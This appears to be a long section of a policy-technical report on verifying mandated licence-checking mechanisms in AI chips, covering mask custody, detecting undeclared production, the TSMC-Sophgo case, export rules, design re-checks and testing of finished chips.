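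In-house mask production is easier to monitor because the mask may never leave the site, so there are fewer handovers and fewer chances for a switch. But one company controls the writer, the repair tool, the scanner and all their records. A merchant mask shop has its own orders, invoices and shipping papers, so a fraud would require both companies to lie consistently. Using a merchant also means a longer journey for the mask, another site to inspect and more people handling the design.

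If processors follow the pattern Tekscend describes, merchants would make the coarse masks for the upper wiring, and the foundry would make the EUV masks for the fine layers, where the enable wire and the licence counter are likely to be. The merchants' independent records would therefore mostly cover masks that are unlikely to contain either circuit. An inspector should put the most effort into the foundry's own mask shop and use the merchants' records to check the other masks. There is a precedent for supervising mask makers directly. The US Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Trusted Supplier Program* accredits mask makers among the suppliers of custom military chips and expects trusted sources to provide an assured "Chain of Custody".

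### Committing to the production records

All these logs sit on the foundry's computers, where an employee or the owner might later edit them. Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* (2026) argues for dealing with that risk now. During wafer testing, the factory burns an identity number into tiny fuses on each modern processor. Under the industry standard, this number typically gives the lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Cankaya thinks TSMC almost certainly has an archive of these numbers, and asks it to put them in a hash tree and publish the new root whenever it adds a batch. This would cost close to nothing and keep the numbers secret, and any later change to the archive would be detectable.

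His worry about insiders has some basis. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about the 2 nm process. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images on TSMC's screens. Someone with similar access might also be able to delete records of smuggled chips from a database. Cankaya adds that a commitment published before a dispute is more believable than one published during it, when people may suspect that a government has pressured the company.

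Cankaya writes about chips and doesn't discuss masks, but the two kinds of record can be linked because the number in a chip identifies its lot and the scanner log identifies the masks used to print that lot. If the foundry also committed to its scanner logs, an inspector could read a suspicious chip's number through the circuit board's test pins, without opening the package, and ask for the matching log entries. The foundry would need only 15 hashes to prove that an entry was among the 32,000 in the committed log.

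A commitment makes later changes to a record detectable, but it doesn't ensure that the record is true. If the foundry records that an approved mask printed a lot when another mask did, the hash will preserve the false entry. A lot that the foundry never records will not be in the tree at all. A hash also can't be used to recover lost data, so if the foundry lost or deleted its archive, the inspector would have a root and nothing to compare it with. Giving the inspector an encrypted copy of the archive would solve this last problem.

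Cankaya finds it "somewhat contrived" that the first account would already be fraudulent, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments much wanted them and secure TSMC's cooperation without any whistleblower noticing. This is a good argument for chips that already exist, since no mandate gave TSMC a reason to lie about them, but it is weak for mask records made under a mandate, when a dishonest foundry would have a motive to lie as it wrote each entry. The foundry would need to commit to those records frequently, perhaps daily, and the inspector would need to compare them with its own readings from the scanners. The foundry would then have to settle on its account before it knew which masks the inspector would examine.

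## Detecting alternate mask sets and undeclared production

The checks described so far cover only the masks that a foundry presents. The foundry could pass them all while keeping other masks in another building, and chips printed from those might lack a working mechanism. Inspectors therefore also have to look for undeclared masks and wafers. A dishonest foundry would hide the masks, so most of the evidence has to come from the materials, machine time and people it needs to use them.

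### Ways around the approved masks

With a full alternate mask set, a foundry could print a chip with no security block, because no layer would have to match the approved version. A partial set allows fewer changes but costs much less. The foundry would use the approved masks for most layers and replace only those for the layers that hold the bypass. Since a bypass can take only a few shapes on one or two metal layers, the foundry might need no more than four new masks, including those for the connectors.

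The 2022 paper *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* notes that a foundry might put a malicious circuit in only some chips in a batch, if the attack is worth more than the extra masks cost. Its example is a batch of at least 100 smart cards for logging in to bank accounts. The foundry uses a separate mask for the chips in a small share of the cards, so an owner who destroys a few cards to inspect them and finds nothing can't conclude that the rest are clean.

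Unlike the foundry in that example, a foundry selling unlocked AI chips needs to know which ones it altered, because it has to deliver them to the customer who paid for them. Somebody must therefore keep a record that separates the unlocked chips from the rest, and an inspector can look for it.

Production at a second site would leave no discrepancy in the declared factory's records. But the second site would need EUV scanners for the finest layers, and only ASML makes them, so a secret factory for 2 or 3 nm chips is much less likely than secret use of a known one. A less ambitious scheme would be to start wafers at the declared factory, record them as scrap once they had transistors, and add the wiring elsewhere.

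Maskless writing needs no plates. A machine steers beams of electrons over the wafer and draws each shape directly, as a mask writer does on a blank. It is slow because the resist reacts only after it has received enough electric charge. The shortest possible time for one layer is

T = D × A / I

where D is the charge needed per square centimetre, A is the area the beams have to draw, and I is their total current. Suppose D is 50 microcoulombs, the shapes cover half of a 300-millimetre wafer (about 350 cm²), and the current is 1 microampere. One layer then takes 17,500 seconds, or almost five hours. A scanner prints more than a hundred wafers in one hour.

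At that speed, drawing all 80 layers would take 16 days per wafer. If about 60 of the example 800 mm² dies fit on a wafer, one machine running nonstop would produce about 1,350 dies a year. If it drew only four layers and scanners printed the rest, it could produce about 27,000. These illustrative figures overstate the output because they leave out the time needed to move and align the wafer. Writing whole layers this way would therefore yield only a small number of undeclared chips. But a beam that altered only a few shapes on a layer already exposed through the approved mask would finish much sooner, so the inspector should log and film any direct-writing machine in the factory.

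### What an alternate set costs

If an advanced set of 80 masks costs $30 million, making a full alternate set for 10,000 chips would add $3,000 to the cost of each chip. A cheat who replaced only four masks, at the average price of $375,000 each, would spend $1.5 million, or $150 a chip.

Masks differ in price, however, and EUV masks cost much more than the coarse ones for the upper wiring. If each of the set's 25 EUV masks cost four times as much as each of the other 55, an EUV mask would cost about $774,000 and each of the others about $194,000. Four extra EUV masks would then add $310 to the cost of each of the 10,000 chips, while four of the others would add $77. The enable wire will probably be on the fine layers, so the added cost is likely to be closer to $310.

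| Chips made | Full set ($30 million) | Four average masks ($1.5 million) | Four EUV masks ($3.1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $30,000 a chip | $1,500 | $3,100 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $150 | $310 |
| 100,000 | $300 | $15 | $31 |

Leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so mask costs would discourage making a full alternate set to produce a thousand chips, but not a hundred thousand. They would hardly discourage making a partial set. A foundry that has already prepared the mask data for an approved chip also needs little extra engineering to change a few shapes, so the main deterrent has to be the chance of getting caught.

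### Accounting for blanks and writer time

Few companies make the blank plates for EUV masks. An inspector who obtained the suppliers' delivery records could compare them with the mask shop's records of how it used the plates. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 EUV blanks in a year, delivers 850 masks, scraps 120 plates and has 30 in stock. The totals agree, but four undeclared masks could be among the 120 plates that the shop recorded as scrap. The inspector has to see the scrapped plates and use their defect maps to confirm that they are the ones the supplier delivered.

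Writing time is a weaker signal. If a fine mask takes ten hours to write, the 55 fine masks in a full set (25 EUV and 30 others) take 550 hours, or 23 days on one machine. A machine that is busy 85 per cent of the time has about 1,300 idle hours a year, so a full set would take more than 40 per cent of them. Four masks would take only 40 hours, which a shop could easily explain as maintenance or test patterns. Accounting for blanks and writer time is therefore quite good at exposing a full set but poor at exposing a partial one, unless the inspector checks every plate.

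### From wafers to exposures to dies

The next check is whether the factory printed more than it declared. Suppose again that it starts 10,000 wafers of the example chip in a year and uses 80 masks, each for one printing step. Assume also that it scraps 300 wafers, on average halfway through production, and reprints 2 per cent of layers to correct faults. Finally, assume that each wafer holds 60 whole dies and that 60 per cent of the finished dies pass their tests.

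| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 10,000 − 300 | 9,700 |
| Scanner passes before reprints | 9,700 × 80 + 300 × 40 | 788,000 |
| Scanner passes with reprints | 788,000 × 1.02 | 803,760 |
| Exposures of whole dies | 803,760 × 60 | 48.2 million |
| Finished dies | 9,700 × 60 | 582,000 |
| Dies that pass testing | 582,000 × 0.6 | 349,200 |

A scanner pass is one wafer going through a scanner once. The inspector compares these figures with three counts: the passes that the inspector's own readers record at the scanners, the dies that the test machines report, and the chips that the company says it sold. Different cheating schemes affect different counts.

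| Scheme | Total scanner passes | Counts for the approved masks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 extra wafers, printed on the declared scanners with a full alternate set | About 40,800 too many | Match |
| 500 declared wafers, with alternate masks for four layers | Match | Four masks are 500 wafers short |
| 300 "scrapped" wafers, secretly finished on site with the approved masks | About 12,200 too many | Masks for the last layers are up to 300 wafers over |
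| 300 "scrapped" wafers, finished at another site | Match | Match |
| All undeclared production at another site | Match | Match |

Reprints make small frauds harder to detect from these totals. If the true reprint rate could be anywhere from 1 to 3 per cent, the expected number of passes is uncertain by about 7,900 either way, enough to hide nearly 100 extra wafers, or about 5,800 dies. The inspector can reduce this uncertainty by matching each reprint to its lot in the scanner logs, since an undeclared lot has no legitimate reason to be in a scanner.

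A foundry could also hide working dies by understating how many passed testing. If it reports that 59 per cent passed when 60 per cent did, 5,820 working dies go unrecorded. The inspector should therefore count the rejected dies and watch them being destroyed. The inspector should do the same with the 300 scrapped wafers, because someone could finish the 18,000 dies on them elsewhere without changing any other count.

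None of these checks would find a secret factory that processed wafers from start to finish. An inspector would need evidence from outside the declared factory, such as records from suppliers of lithography scanners and mask blanks. Proposals for monitoring chip production also rely on such records.

### Marks on the die and people who know

Chip designers often print labels in a corner of the die, including a revision letter for each mask, so that engineers can tell from a photograph which version they have. A mandate could require every approved mask to print its own serial mark. This would expose careless mistakes and mixed-up revisions, but a dishonest foundry could copy the marks.

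The identity number that the factory burns into each chip is harder to fake consistently, because it includes a lot number that should appear in the foundry's records. A cheat could copy the numbers of declared chips onto undeclared ones, but if the inspector found two chips with the same lot, wafer and position, at least one of the numbers must be false.

An alternate set also requires the cooperation of the people who prepare the altered data, write and inspect the masks, load them into scanners, and send the finished chips to the right buyer. Test engineers would probably notice the difference too, since an unlocked chip would run without the required licence. Some of these people might not understand what they were handling, and a partial set needs fewer of them than a secret factory. Even so, a whistleblower could report a fraud that left the accounts balanced. A regulator could offer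 whistleblowers a share of any penalty. A tenth of a $1 billion fine would be $100 million, far more than most engineers could expect from keeping quiet.

### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

The best-known recent case of a foundry making chips for a forbidden customer, the Chinese electronics company Huawei, did not involve a hidden mask set. Huawei has for years been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, and in 2020 the United States tightened the restrictions on chips made for it. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) describes Sophgo as a front company for Huawei and says it ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei.

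Sophgo disputes this. When TSMC stopped supplying it, Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. It also gave TSMC a report intended to clear its name.

The order came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor with several dies in one package, and found that TSMC had made one of them. A Reuters report in The Japan Times (2025) cited two unnamed people who said that the die matched the one TSMC had made for Sophgo. The teardown alone could show who had made the die, but linking it to a particular customer must also have required information about Sophgo's order.

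Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching the Sophgo design, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. If that estimate and the $500 million figure are both right, each die cost about $170. A full $30 million mask set would have added only about $10 per die, so the price of masks would not deter anyone producing at that scale.

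Analysis of a finished chip exposed the order too late to stop it. In October 2025, a year after TSMC halted shipments, TechInsights reported finding TSMC-made dies in several samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). Huawei was probably still using stockpiled dies.

TSMC had the layout file, the masks and, very likely, an older design to compare them with before it printed any wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that the die closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei. Software that searches layouts by their geometry might have detected the resemblance at tape-out, whichever customer was named on the order. TSMC's order checks evidently did not catch it.

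The case is weak evidence about dishonest foundries, since nothing public shows that TSMC knew where the dies were going. It is much stronger evidence that a customer can lie about a chip that the foundry makes openly. Under a mandate, a designer could similarly describe an AI chip as something else, so that nobody submitted its masks for inspection. The scanner logs and wafer counts would still match, because the factory would have declared every wafer, but as the wrong type of chip.

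#### Penalties

There is no public record of TSMC paying a penalty. In April 2025, two people told Reuters that the company might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that the law allows penalties of up to twice the value of an unauthorised transaction, or about $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. The department normally starts by sending a proposed charging letter that lists the violations, and the company has 30 days to respond. The House committee's August 2026 letter still called the penalty "potential".

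Two settled cases suggest how much the outcome could vary:

- Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over hard drives worth more than $1.1 billion that it had shipped to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). That is about 27 per cent of their value.
- Applied Materials, which makes chip factory equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million over about $126 million of equipment sent to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, as Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports. That is twice the value.

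At those two rates, TSMC would owe roughly $136 million or $1 billion. Only the higher figure would exceed what it received for the wafers.

### The foundry due diligence rule

The Commerce Department responded in January 2025 with a rule known in the industry as the foundry due diligence rule. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), explains why the earlier safeguards failed. Foundries were supposed to investigate orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory AI processors use. But chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and a customer could order a smaller die and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

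The bureau also found that contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance can be hard to judge even with the file. It therefore chose the manufacturing process and the number of transistors as measures because they are easier to verify. The foundry knows the process and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company.

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule requires a foundry to presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip, which needs an export licence. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, explains that rebutting this presumption takes a statement about the chip from a trusted designer, the foundry itself or an approved packaging company. The transistor limit is about 30 to 40 billion, depending on the chip's memory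 and the year of export.

The January 2025 rule named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 approved packaging companies. Other designers could qualify as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, had no Chinese parent company, and gave the foundry information about themselves. Every quarter, the foundry had to report the names and quantities of each authorized designer's restricted chips to the bureau. An inspector could use these reports as the declared output in the reconciliation above.

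#### Its status since 2025

The foundry rule depended on a worldwide licence requirement in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that this had left the foundry rule without the requirement that made it effective. In its own letter, the House committee called the legal position ambiguous and asked the bureau to confirm that the rule still applied, though it added that, as far as it knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

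The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule also requires a licence for restricted AI chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chips are going, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Designers in China and many other countries, or with parent companies there, can no longer rebut the presumption in some of the ways they could before. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

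The new BIS chip rule seems to reach well beyond AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC held some shipments while it checked designers' compliance, though TSMC hasn't confirmed this. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule also covers processors for smartphones and self-driving cars. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli designers cannot become authorized and face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

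#### What a mask inspector could borrow

The rule covers false orders but not hidden masks. It depends heavily on statements from companies that the government trusts, and on the foundry to collect them. A dishonest foundry would leave undeclared wafers out of its reports. Vetting designers can also fail. A separate report by the House Select Committee on China found that Chinese firms use shell companies to evade foundries' checks.

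Still, a mandate could adopt the rule's presumption and treat every mask set for a 16/14 nm or more advanced process as a set for an AI chip. The foundry would have to submit each set for inspection unless the layout showed otherwise. The inspector could count the transistors with the software that extracts a netlist from the layout, rather than rely on anyone's statement. If a die had too many, the inspector would examine it more closely, regardless of who had ordered it or what they called it.

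The drawback is the workload, because phone processors, car chips and many other products use the same processes. Their designers would have to let an inspector's software read files that have nothing to do with AI. Running the count at the foundry and releasing only the total would reduce the intrusion. The transistor threshold would have to be low enough to catch a design split into several smaller dies, as many AI processors already are, but a lower threshold would send more ordinary chips for closer examination.

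## Re-checking the design after engineering changes

Companies rarely sell only one version of a chip. Engineers revise the design to fix bugs found in the first wafers, increase the share of dies that work, make the chip faster, or reduce the cost of each die. After each change, an inspector must determine how much of the original approval still holds. Repeating the whole examination every time would be slow, but accepting the designer's description of the change would defeat the purpose of inspecting.

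### Kinds of change

Engineers name steppings with a letter and a number. By a common convention, a new letter (A0 to B0) means new base layers, and a new number (A0 to A1) means new metal layers only. Not every company follows this convention, so an inspector can't rely on the name to tell which layers changed.

A full revision is the most extensive change. The team edits the code, and software then chooses the gates, places them and routes the wires again. Even a small edit can move many gates, so nearly every hash changes and the foundry needs a complete new mask set. The inspector has to treat the result as a new chip but can reuse some earlier work. Only the edited code has to be read again, and if the security block is a hard block, software can find it in its new position and confirm that its shapes are the same.

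A metal-only change keeps the base layers and rewires the transistors already there. Suppose a gate combines two signals with OR when it should use AND. Software finds a spare AND gate nearby, moves the wires to it and ties the old gate's inputs to a fixed value. Some designs also include filler cells of unconnected transistors, which new wiring can turn into the gates engineers need. If the company has held back some wafers with finished transistors, it can add the corrected wiring as soon as the new masks arrive, which saves weeks.

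The unchanged base layers help the inspector, because any gate in the new version must use transistors that were in the approved one. But a cheat could still use spare cells to add bypass logic by changing only the wiring. The inspector should list the spare cells at the original approval, and could ask the designer to keep them away from the enable signal, though this would make the mechanism harder to repair.

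A change to a mask-programmed ROM may need just one new mask, since designers usually set all the bits in a single layer. The number of changed bits is a poor measure of the size of the edit, because adding one instruction can shift everything after it to a new address. The inspector has to read the new source code, compile it independently and compare the output with the bits in the layout. A new public key should also require written confirmation from whoever issues the licences.

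Foundry-side adjustments, such as rerunning OPC after a change of resist, produce new masks but do not change the layout. Every hash of the layout still matches, and the designer may not know about the change. The foundry therefore has to declare these adjustments, and the inspector has to repeat the simulation and mask inspection for the affected layers.

### How often chips change

*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives the latest results of a long-running survey by Siemens EDA, a design-software company. Only 5 per cent of participants working on custom chips said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Most reported several "spins", or rounds of manufacture, before production. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, put the historical figure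 at around 30 per cent.

The survey is a rough guide to leading AI chips. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a summary of the findings, reports that 320 participants worked on custom chips and that CPU, GPU and AI-accelerator projects were strongly represented. Siemens also warns that a change in recruitment affects comparisons with studies from before 2024. The summary doesn't give the number of masks that changed in each spin, so readers can't tell from it how many revisions were small. Still, an inspector should expect almost every chip to need at least one re-check.

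According to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, the B0 stepping of OpenAI's first AI chip, Jalapeño, reportedly gives up to 25 per cent better performance per watt than A0. If OpenAI follows the usual naming, B0 has new base layers, so an approval of A0 would have covered very little of it. OpenAI also used AI to get from the first code to tape-out in nine months, compared with an old baseline that its head of hardware, Richard Ho, puts at 18 months to two years. Ho doubts the company will repeat that pace back to back, but faster design would leave inspectors less time between versions.

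### Nvidia's Blackwell masks

Nvidia announced its Blackwell AI chips in March 2024 and said they would ship in the second quarter. In early August, the news site The Information reported a design flaw, as Fortune (2024) recounts. On 28 August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had shipped samples and had changed the GPU's mask to improve production yield, the share of dies that work. She expected the production ramp to begin in the fourth quarter of Nvidia's financial year (late October 2024 to late January 2025) and to bring in several billion dollars that quarter, according to Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

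An analyst asked whether anything else had changed, including the packaging. According to Quartz, chief executive Jensen Huang replied that the mask change was complete and that "there were no functional changes necessary". In October, TechCentral reports, he said that Blackwell "was functional" but had a design flaw that made the yield low. He said the flaw was "100% Nvidia's fault" and that TSMC had helped to fix it.

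The flaw was expensive. Nvidia's inventory provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material were $908 million, many times the price of a new mask set, according to Game Industry Library's summary of the company's quarterly filing.

If a mandate had applied, the inspector could have tested Huang's claim with an equivalence check between the old and new netlists. The check should find no differences when a fix changes no functions, which makes a yield fix easier to clear than a bug fix. The claim alone would not have been enough, because a designer who tied the enable signal high could also say, with some justification, that the chip computed exactly as before. Nvidia's statements also did not give the number of masks or the layers involved, which an inspector would need to know first.

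There would also have been little time to re-check the design. Fabrication takes at least eight weeks, and packaging follows, so the first production wafers had to enter the factory by about October for chips to ship in November or December. That left a few weeks after the August announcement, and perhaps less if Nvidia had already started wafers.

### Sorting harmless changes from dangerous ones

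No published standard for re-approving a mandated circuit seems to exist, so the following procedure adapts the checks that chip companies run on their own revisions:

1. The designer declares the changed layers, the reason for the change and the affected connections. The foundry declares any adjustment of its own.
2. The inspector computes the hash tree of the new merged layout and compares it with the approved one. If a layer that nobody declared has changed, the process stops until someone explains it.
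3. The designer supplies the old layout, which the inspector checks against the old root. Software subtracts the old layout from the new one wherever the hashes differ, extracts the new netlist and lists every connection that has changed.
4. The inspector compares those changes with a protected list, drawn up at the original approval. It covers the security block, the wires and gates that feed it or carry its output, and the circuits in the cores that obey it. Any change to something on the list triggers a full re-check of the mechanism.
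5. Other changes get an equivalence check, and the inspector commits to the new layout.
6. The inspector simulates and inspects the new masks, and the foundry retires the old ones under the same supervision as worn-out masks.

To keep the protected list short, the inspector can leave out the circuits that feed the security block's data inputs, having already proved that the block rejects an invalid licence whatever arrives there. Otherwise the list would include almost every circuit on the chip, because licences arrive over the same internal connections as other data. The list must include the block's power, clock, reset and test connections, because the proof assumes that they work correctly.

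Sorting fixes by location would be too crude. If the enable wires and the gates they control pass through 100 of the example die's 800 windows, a fix that touches 20 windows at random has about a 7 per cent chance of missing all 100. The inspector can use the hashes to find where to look, but has to judge each fix by connections and shapes.

Shapes matter because a netlist records only which components connect. If a designer made the security block's power wire much thinner, the netlist would stay the same, but the wire might fail after a few months of use. The inspector should therefore treat any new shape on a protected wire, or any new wire right beside one, as a change to the mechanism.

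The equivalence check also needs a reference suited to the type of change. A yield fix shouldn't change the logic, so the inspector can compare the new netlist with the old one. A bug fix changes the logic on purpose, so the inspector has to read the edited code, compare the new netlist with it, and confirm that everything the edit shouldn't affect still matches the old version.

### Six new masks out of eighty

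Suppose the designer of the example chip finds a bug after the first wafers return. The repair changes metal layers 4, 5 and 6 and the connector layers directly below each of them. If each of those layers uses one mask, six of the 80 masks change. The repair brings 12 spare gates into use and affects four windows on each layer, so 24 of the chip's 48,000 hashes differ. (This assumes that the designer adjusts the fill metal only near the repair. Rerunning the fill software over whole layers could change up to 4,800 hashes for no useful reason, and a mandate should forbid it.)

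In a harmless version, the 12 gates correct the order in which the memory controller handles requests. In a dangerous version, 11 of them do the same, and the twelfth is an OR gate on the wire that reloads the licence counter when a valid licence arrives. Its other input comes from a register that the chip's firmware can set. The designer says this lets engineers revive test chips whose licences have expired. That may be true, but it would also let firmware reload the counter indefinitely without a valid licence.

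| Check | Harmless repair | Repair that reaches the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that differ | The six declared | The six declared |
| Hashes that differ | 24 | 24 |
| New netlist against the edited code | Match | Match |
| Changes to protected connections | None | One |
| Outcome | New commitment | Full re-check |

Both versions pass the equivalence check because the designer put the extra gate in the code as well. Only the protected list distinguishes them. In the full re-check, the inspector tries to prove that the counter goes up only when the security block accepts a valid licence. The tool returns a counterexample in which firmware writes to the register and the counter reloads. Because the inspector works from the layout, the designer can remove the gate before anyone pays for masks.

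The harmless repair still requires inspecting six masks. If all six are EUV masks, scanning and handling take 36 hours at the six hours per mask assumed earlier, or about 42 hours if the machine runs 85 per cent of the time.

If an engineering change replaces six masks and the old ones stay on site, the factory could print a wafer lot with any mixture of old and new masks. Six layers with two choices each give 64 combinations, and the inspector has approved only two, the all-old set and the all-new set. Most mixtures would produce broken chips, but a designer could plan the two versions so that an old mask on layer 5 and a new one on layer 6 together create a bypass that neither version contains. The inspector should therefore approve complete sets and check the scanner logs for lots that mix them. Lots partly printed when the change arrives may have to finish on the old masks, so the factory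 can retire the old set only after the last of those lots is done.

### The cost of delay

If "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue in a quarter means $3 billion, that is about $33 million a day, and a 42-hour inspection that held up all production would delay nearly $60 million of sales. By comparison, six new EUV masks would cost about $4.6 million at the price assumed earlier. Kress said demand was well above supply, so much of the delayed revenue would not be lost, but a company facing that delay will press hard for an exception.

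Exceptions for urgent fixes would soon become the normal route. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that 75 per cent of projects in the 2024 survey were behind schedule, and a team that is already late will treat almost any fix as urgent. Some of the most urgent fixes may also concern the mechanism itself. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes security problems as an increasingly visible cause of new spins. If someone finds a way to forge licences, each week of review delays the corrected chip by a week, but a hurried repair to the licence checker is the change that most needs review.

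A better arrangement is to let the foundry print wafers immediately but release no chips until the re-check is complete. A full revision leaves at least eight weeks for the re-check. A metal-only change on held wafers leaves less, though the foundry still needs time to build the wiring above the changed layers. The company would risk having to scrap the wafers, much as it already does when it starts production before it finishes testing a design.

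The inspector should limit how many lots can start this way, because a regulator would find it hard to reject a billion dollars' worth of chips waiting in the factory over one gate. If the change repairs a flaw in the mechanism, the inspector should also stop the release of chips with the old version, so that the company can't gain by selling them while the repair is under review.

### When small changes add up

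A series of revisions can also undo an approval even if none of them changes anything on the protected list. Suppose the original chip has a few small processors for housekeeping, which run without a licence and provide 0.5 per cent of its computing power. If each revision doubles that share, it reaches 16 per cent after five revisions. No revision adds more than 8 percentage points, and the enable signal can still stop every core it originally controlled, but a buyer with enough chips could do serious AI work without a licence.

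Tolerances can drift in the same way. If an inspector compared each new set of mask data with the previous one and accepted edge movements of 2 nm, seven rounds of OPC adjustments could close a 14 nm gap. Simulating the printed shapes and comparing them with the approved layout avoids this, because that layout stays fixed. Exceptions can also cause drift. An equivalence check usually comes with a list of blocks that the tool skipped, and if each revision adds to the previous revision's list, the check gradually covers less of the chip.

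The inspector should compare each new version of the design with the originally approved version as well as the one before it. Comparing with the previous version keeps the work small because it shows only the latest changes. The comparison with the original shows all the changes since approval, and gives the inspector another chance to notice something that an earlier re-check missed.

After a full revision, subtracting the original layout no longer helps, because nearly every shape has moved. The original approval should also include requirements that don't depend on geometry. For the example chip, it could require that the cores stop when the enable signal is 0, that only a valid licence can reload the counter, and that no more than 1 per cent of the chip's computing power works without a licence. The inspector would test each new version against all three requirements. The design with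 the growing housekeeping processors would fail at the second doubling, when their share reached 2 per cent.

Requirements written in advance won't cover every trick, so a mandate should also require a complete new examination at fixed points, such as every full revision and every third metal-only change. It has to start from the original requirements, or a designer could use it to make accumulated changes the new baseline.

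## Testing samples of finished chips

A chip can break the rules even if its design, masks and every revision passed inspection. After fabrication, companies set fuses, load firmware and assemble dies into packages, and any of those steps could disable a mandated mechanism. An inspector has to look for these faults in the finished chip. The tests range from harmless checks that take minutes to destructive ones that take days.

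### Functional and cryptographic tests

The obvious test is to try to use the chip without permission. For the licence-checking example, the inspector would switch on a chip that has no licence and start a computation, which should not run. The inspector would then try an expired licence, a licence with one altered bit, a licence signed with the wrong key and a licence made for another chip. Finally, the inspector would load a valid short-term licence and check that the cores stop when it expires. A chip whose enable signal someone had tied high would fail the first test within seconds.

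If the whole sequence takes five minutes per chip and each chip has one die, four test stations could check all 349,200 working dies from the example factory's year of production, so the inspector wouldn't need to sample.

A careful cheater would therefore hide the bypass behind a trigger, such as the secret 64-bit number discussed earlier. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need 585 years to try them all, so the search for triggers should be done with proofs on the netlist.

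Cryptographic tests check the chip's identity and its firmware. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from an Oxford research group, describes two kinds. In a liveness ping, the inspector sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip answers using a private key stored inside it. In remote attestation, the chip uses the key to certify which code it is running, typically by signing a hash of the firmware, which the inspector compares with the hash of the approved version.

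Both tests fail if someone has copied the key, because another computer could then give the right answers. Harack and colleagues note that one existing standard relies on a secret that manufacturers often load into each device after making it, and that there are serious open questions about how well chips protect such keys. A mandate should therefore cover the room where the manufacturer loads the keys, or require each chip to generate its own key and never release it. A secure key shows only that the security block works, so the inspector still has to run the licence tests to see whether the compute cores obey it.

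### Power and electromagnetic comparison

A chip draws more current when more of its transistors switch, so a recording of its power use, called a trace, depends on the code it runs. An inspector can record traces from chips known to be good and then look for chips whose traces differ. The inspector can also compare chips' electromagnetic emissions, measured with a probe held near each chip, but these results are harder to repeat because they depend on exactly where the probe sits.

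*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the power method on a small microcontroller that encrypted messages. The researchers trained software on 1,600 traces from the original firmware and used another 400 to set an alarm threshold that 1 per cent of good traces would cross. They then loaded firmware with four malicious additions and recorded 2,000 traces. The software flagged 93.2 per cent of these, or 97.1 per cent if the researchers accepted false alarms on 5 per cent of good traces.

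The results were much less even when they tested the additions one at a time, again with 1 per cent false alarms:

| Malicious addition | Traces flagged |
|---|---|
| Extra computation, triggered by one value of the input's first byte | 100% |
| Delay loop after the encryption | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in each encrypted message | 52.6% |
| Hidden command that returns a secret | 0% |

The software missed the hidden command because the test never ran it, and it would miss a bypass that waits for a trigger for the same reason. The paper calls this result no better than chance, but its score for separating good traces from tampered ones was 0.000, and guessing would give 0.5. If that figure is right, nearly every trace from the tampered firmware looked more normal than the good traces. Something other than the tampering, perhaps drift in the equipment, must have affected the scores, so the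 high detection rates may be partly accidental too. All the traces also came from one microcontroller in one session, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary differences between chips would hide the signs of tampering.

Even with the published rates, most alarms would be false. If 10 chips in a shipment of 10,000 had altered firmware, the test would flag about nine of them, along with about 100 good chips. The test would still be useful, because the inspector would have about 110 chips to examine closely instead of 10,000.

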